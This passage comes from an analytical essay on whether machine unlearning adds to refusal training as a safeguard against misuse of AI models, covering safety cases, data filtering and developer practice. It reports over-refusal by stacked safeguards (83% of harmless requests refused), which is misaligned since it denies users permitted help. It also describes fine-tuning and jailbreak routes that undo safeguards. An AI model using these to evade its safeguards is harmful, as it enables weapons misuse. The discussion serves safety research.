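Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. Such access weakens the second premise, because the same harmless training can undo both safeguards, as it did in Łucki and colleagues' study. When Sasaki and colleagues trained an Exclusive Unlearning model on 400 general instructions, the attack success rate rose to about 40%. They conclude that the method suppresses harmful capabilities without fully erasing them, and recommend it only for models that nobody will fine-tune afterwards.

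The company can't solve this by checking customers' data for hazardous material, because the data may not contain any. A customer might remove the safeguards by accident, although Dang and colleagues' results with Wikipedia text suggest that an ordinary fine-tuning job may restore only part of the knowledge.

The company still controls everything around the model. It can test each customer's version for refusals and hazardous knowledge before deploying it, and screen prompts and replies with a separate system that the customer's training doesn't change. Such a filter complements refusal training better than unlearning does here.

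### Open weights

Once a developer has published the weights, an attacker can take as long as necessary and deal with the safeguards one after the other. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite work from 2026 by McKenzie and colleagues, who defeated a series of safeguards in just this way. Probabilities of failure matter less here than the attacker's total effort. If undoing refusal training costs $c_A$ and undoing unlearning costs $c_B$, then

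$$\max(c_A, c_B) \le \text{total cost} \le c_A + c_B.$$

The total effort needed to undo both unlearning and refusal training is close to its lower limit when one round of fine-tuning undoes both, and close to its upper limit when each needs separate work. With current methods, each takes little effort to undo, so even the upper limit offers little protection.

If the knowledge were actually removed, an attacker would have to find hazardous text and train the model on it. Developers can leave knowledge out by filtering the training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that, for a model with 1.8 billion weights, filtering out individual tokens of medical text set it back on medicine as much as cutting its training computation about 7,000-fold.

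### "Cannot" and "will not" in safety cases

Developers sometimes present the evidence for releasing a model as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. Developers can argue that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm (an inability case), or that safeguards will stop people from using that capability even if the model has it (a control case).

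An inability case is much the stronger of the two, but it must meet a high standard. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a system that couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. According to *Safety Cases* (2024), the claim that a system is unable to cause serious harm should hold even if the developer published the weights and removed every restriction. To test the claim, a team chooses tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones and fine-tunes the model to do them. The claim holds only if the model still fails and fine-tuning reliably brings out what a model can do.

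Suppressed knowledge does not meet this standard. Testers would recover an RMU model's knowledge as soon as they fine-tuned it. The model's low score before fine-tuning is evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use, so the score belongs in a control case, alongside the evidence on refusals.

A developer could argue that knowledge only fine-tuning can reach is effectively absent, as long as the company keeps the model's weights secure and offers no fine-tuning. *Safety Cases* does limit the claim to realistic settings. But secure weights and restricted fine-tuning are themselves safeguards, so an argument that depends on them is a control case.

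Data filtering comes closer to supporting an inability case, although a filtered model can still learn from hazardous text. The developer would have to say how much text and computing power an attacker could plausibly get, and show that the model stays harmless up to that limit. The developer would also have to account for people who put the missing facts in the prompt.

The difference matters because it has become harder for developers to claim that their most capable models are unable to cause serious harm. O'Brien and colleagues collected statements from 2025 in which Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution, and Google expected that later versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach one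 of its critical capability levels. Unlearning would be very useful if it let developers claim inability again for such models, but suppressing dangerous capabilities can't do that.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sketches the alternative, an argument that safeguards keep the risk from misuse below a chosen threshold. It allows for safeguards weakening over time by assuming that the developer can notice the growing risk and respond before it crosses the threshold, with one month as a placeholder for how long this takes. Suppression could have a place in such an argument for a model on a company's servers, where the company can respond to a new attack. If the weights are published, the company can't correct the copies that people have already downloaded.

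### What correlated layers still add

Defenders of unlearning can accept all this and reply that a correlated safeguard is still worth having. Alotaibi and Ahmed make the general point that a second safeguard helps whenever it blocks anything that the first lets through. The reduction in the failure rate is

$$p_A\,\big(1 - P(\text{B fails} \mid \text{A fails})\big).$$

In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5, adding the second layer cuts the failure rate by 4.5 percentage points, from 10% to 5.5%. That is far less than the nine-point cut we would get if the layers failed independently, but most developers would still want it if it had no downsides.

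Adding a safeguard usually makes a model less useful. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the full set of seven safeguards refused 83% of a group of harmless requests, while the model alone refused 8%. Adding up the refusals of the separate safeguards would have predicted 60%, so the combination caused refusals that none of the safeguards caused alone. Unlearning can also remove useful knowledge, as it did in Li and colleagues' RMU model, which lost knowledge of virology and computer security. Barez and colleagues warn that such losses can accumulate when developers combine several safety techniques. The useful comparison is therefore between unlearning and other safeguards, such as a better filter, that would reduce the model's usefulness by the same amount.

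A second reply is that many attackers have limited skill and patience. Someone who copies a jailbreak from the internet may get past the refusals of a model on a company's server but have no idea how to deal with gibberish about viruses. Wrong answers could be an even better barrier. When a jailbreak defeats refusal training, the attacker can see that it has worked, because the model starts to help. An unlearned model may reply with a fluent falsehood, and a person without training in biology might not notice. (Neither would an honest student, which is a reason to be careful with this kind of protection.)

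This reply is reasonable as long as the attacker can only interact with the model through text and the unlearning method has held up against many kinds of prompts. It supports using unlearning as a modest extra barrier for a model that a company runs on its own servers. It does little to justify publishing the weights of a model that would otherwise be too dangerous to release, because one skilled person can restore the knowledge and share the restored model with everyone else.

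### What developers say they do

Public statements from developers lean towards keeping hazardous knowledge out of the model from the start. Anthropic writes on its Alignment Science Blog that existing unlearning methods can struggle to remove harmful information after pretraining without damaging other abilities, citing Łucki and colleagues and Deeb and Roger. Its researchers instead used a classifier to find and remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data, and linked the work to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The post describes an experiment and doesn't establish that any particular Claude model was trained on data filtered this way.

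OpenAI reports in the model card for GPT-OSS, an open-weight model, that it filtered data for safety. O'Brien and colleagues cite this as one of several such reports by developers. None of these developers had described how they filtered the data, so outsiders can't judge from the reports how much hazardous material the filters missed or whether the resulting models lack hazardous knowledge.

Anthropic has also experimented with a way to make removal easier later. During training, a method called GRAM sends what a model learns about each sensitive subject to a separate module. In one experiment the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. Deleting a module removed the ability about as well as never training on the subject, with no loss of general performance. When the researchers then trained the model on a small amount of malicious data,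 it resisted relearning about as well as a model trained with that subject filtered out of its data. A developer could in principle train one model, then keep the virology module for vetted scientists and delete it for everyone else. But the developer would still have to decide before training which subjects might need removing, and unlearning was meant to make that unnecessary.
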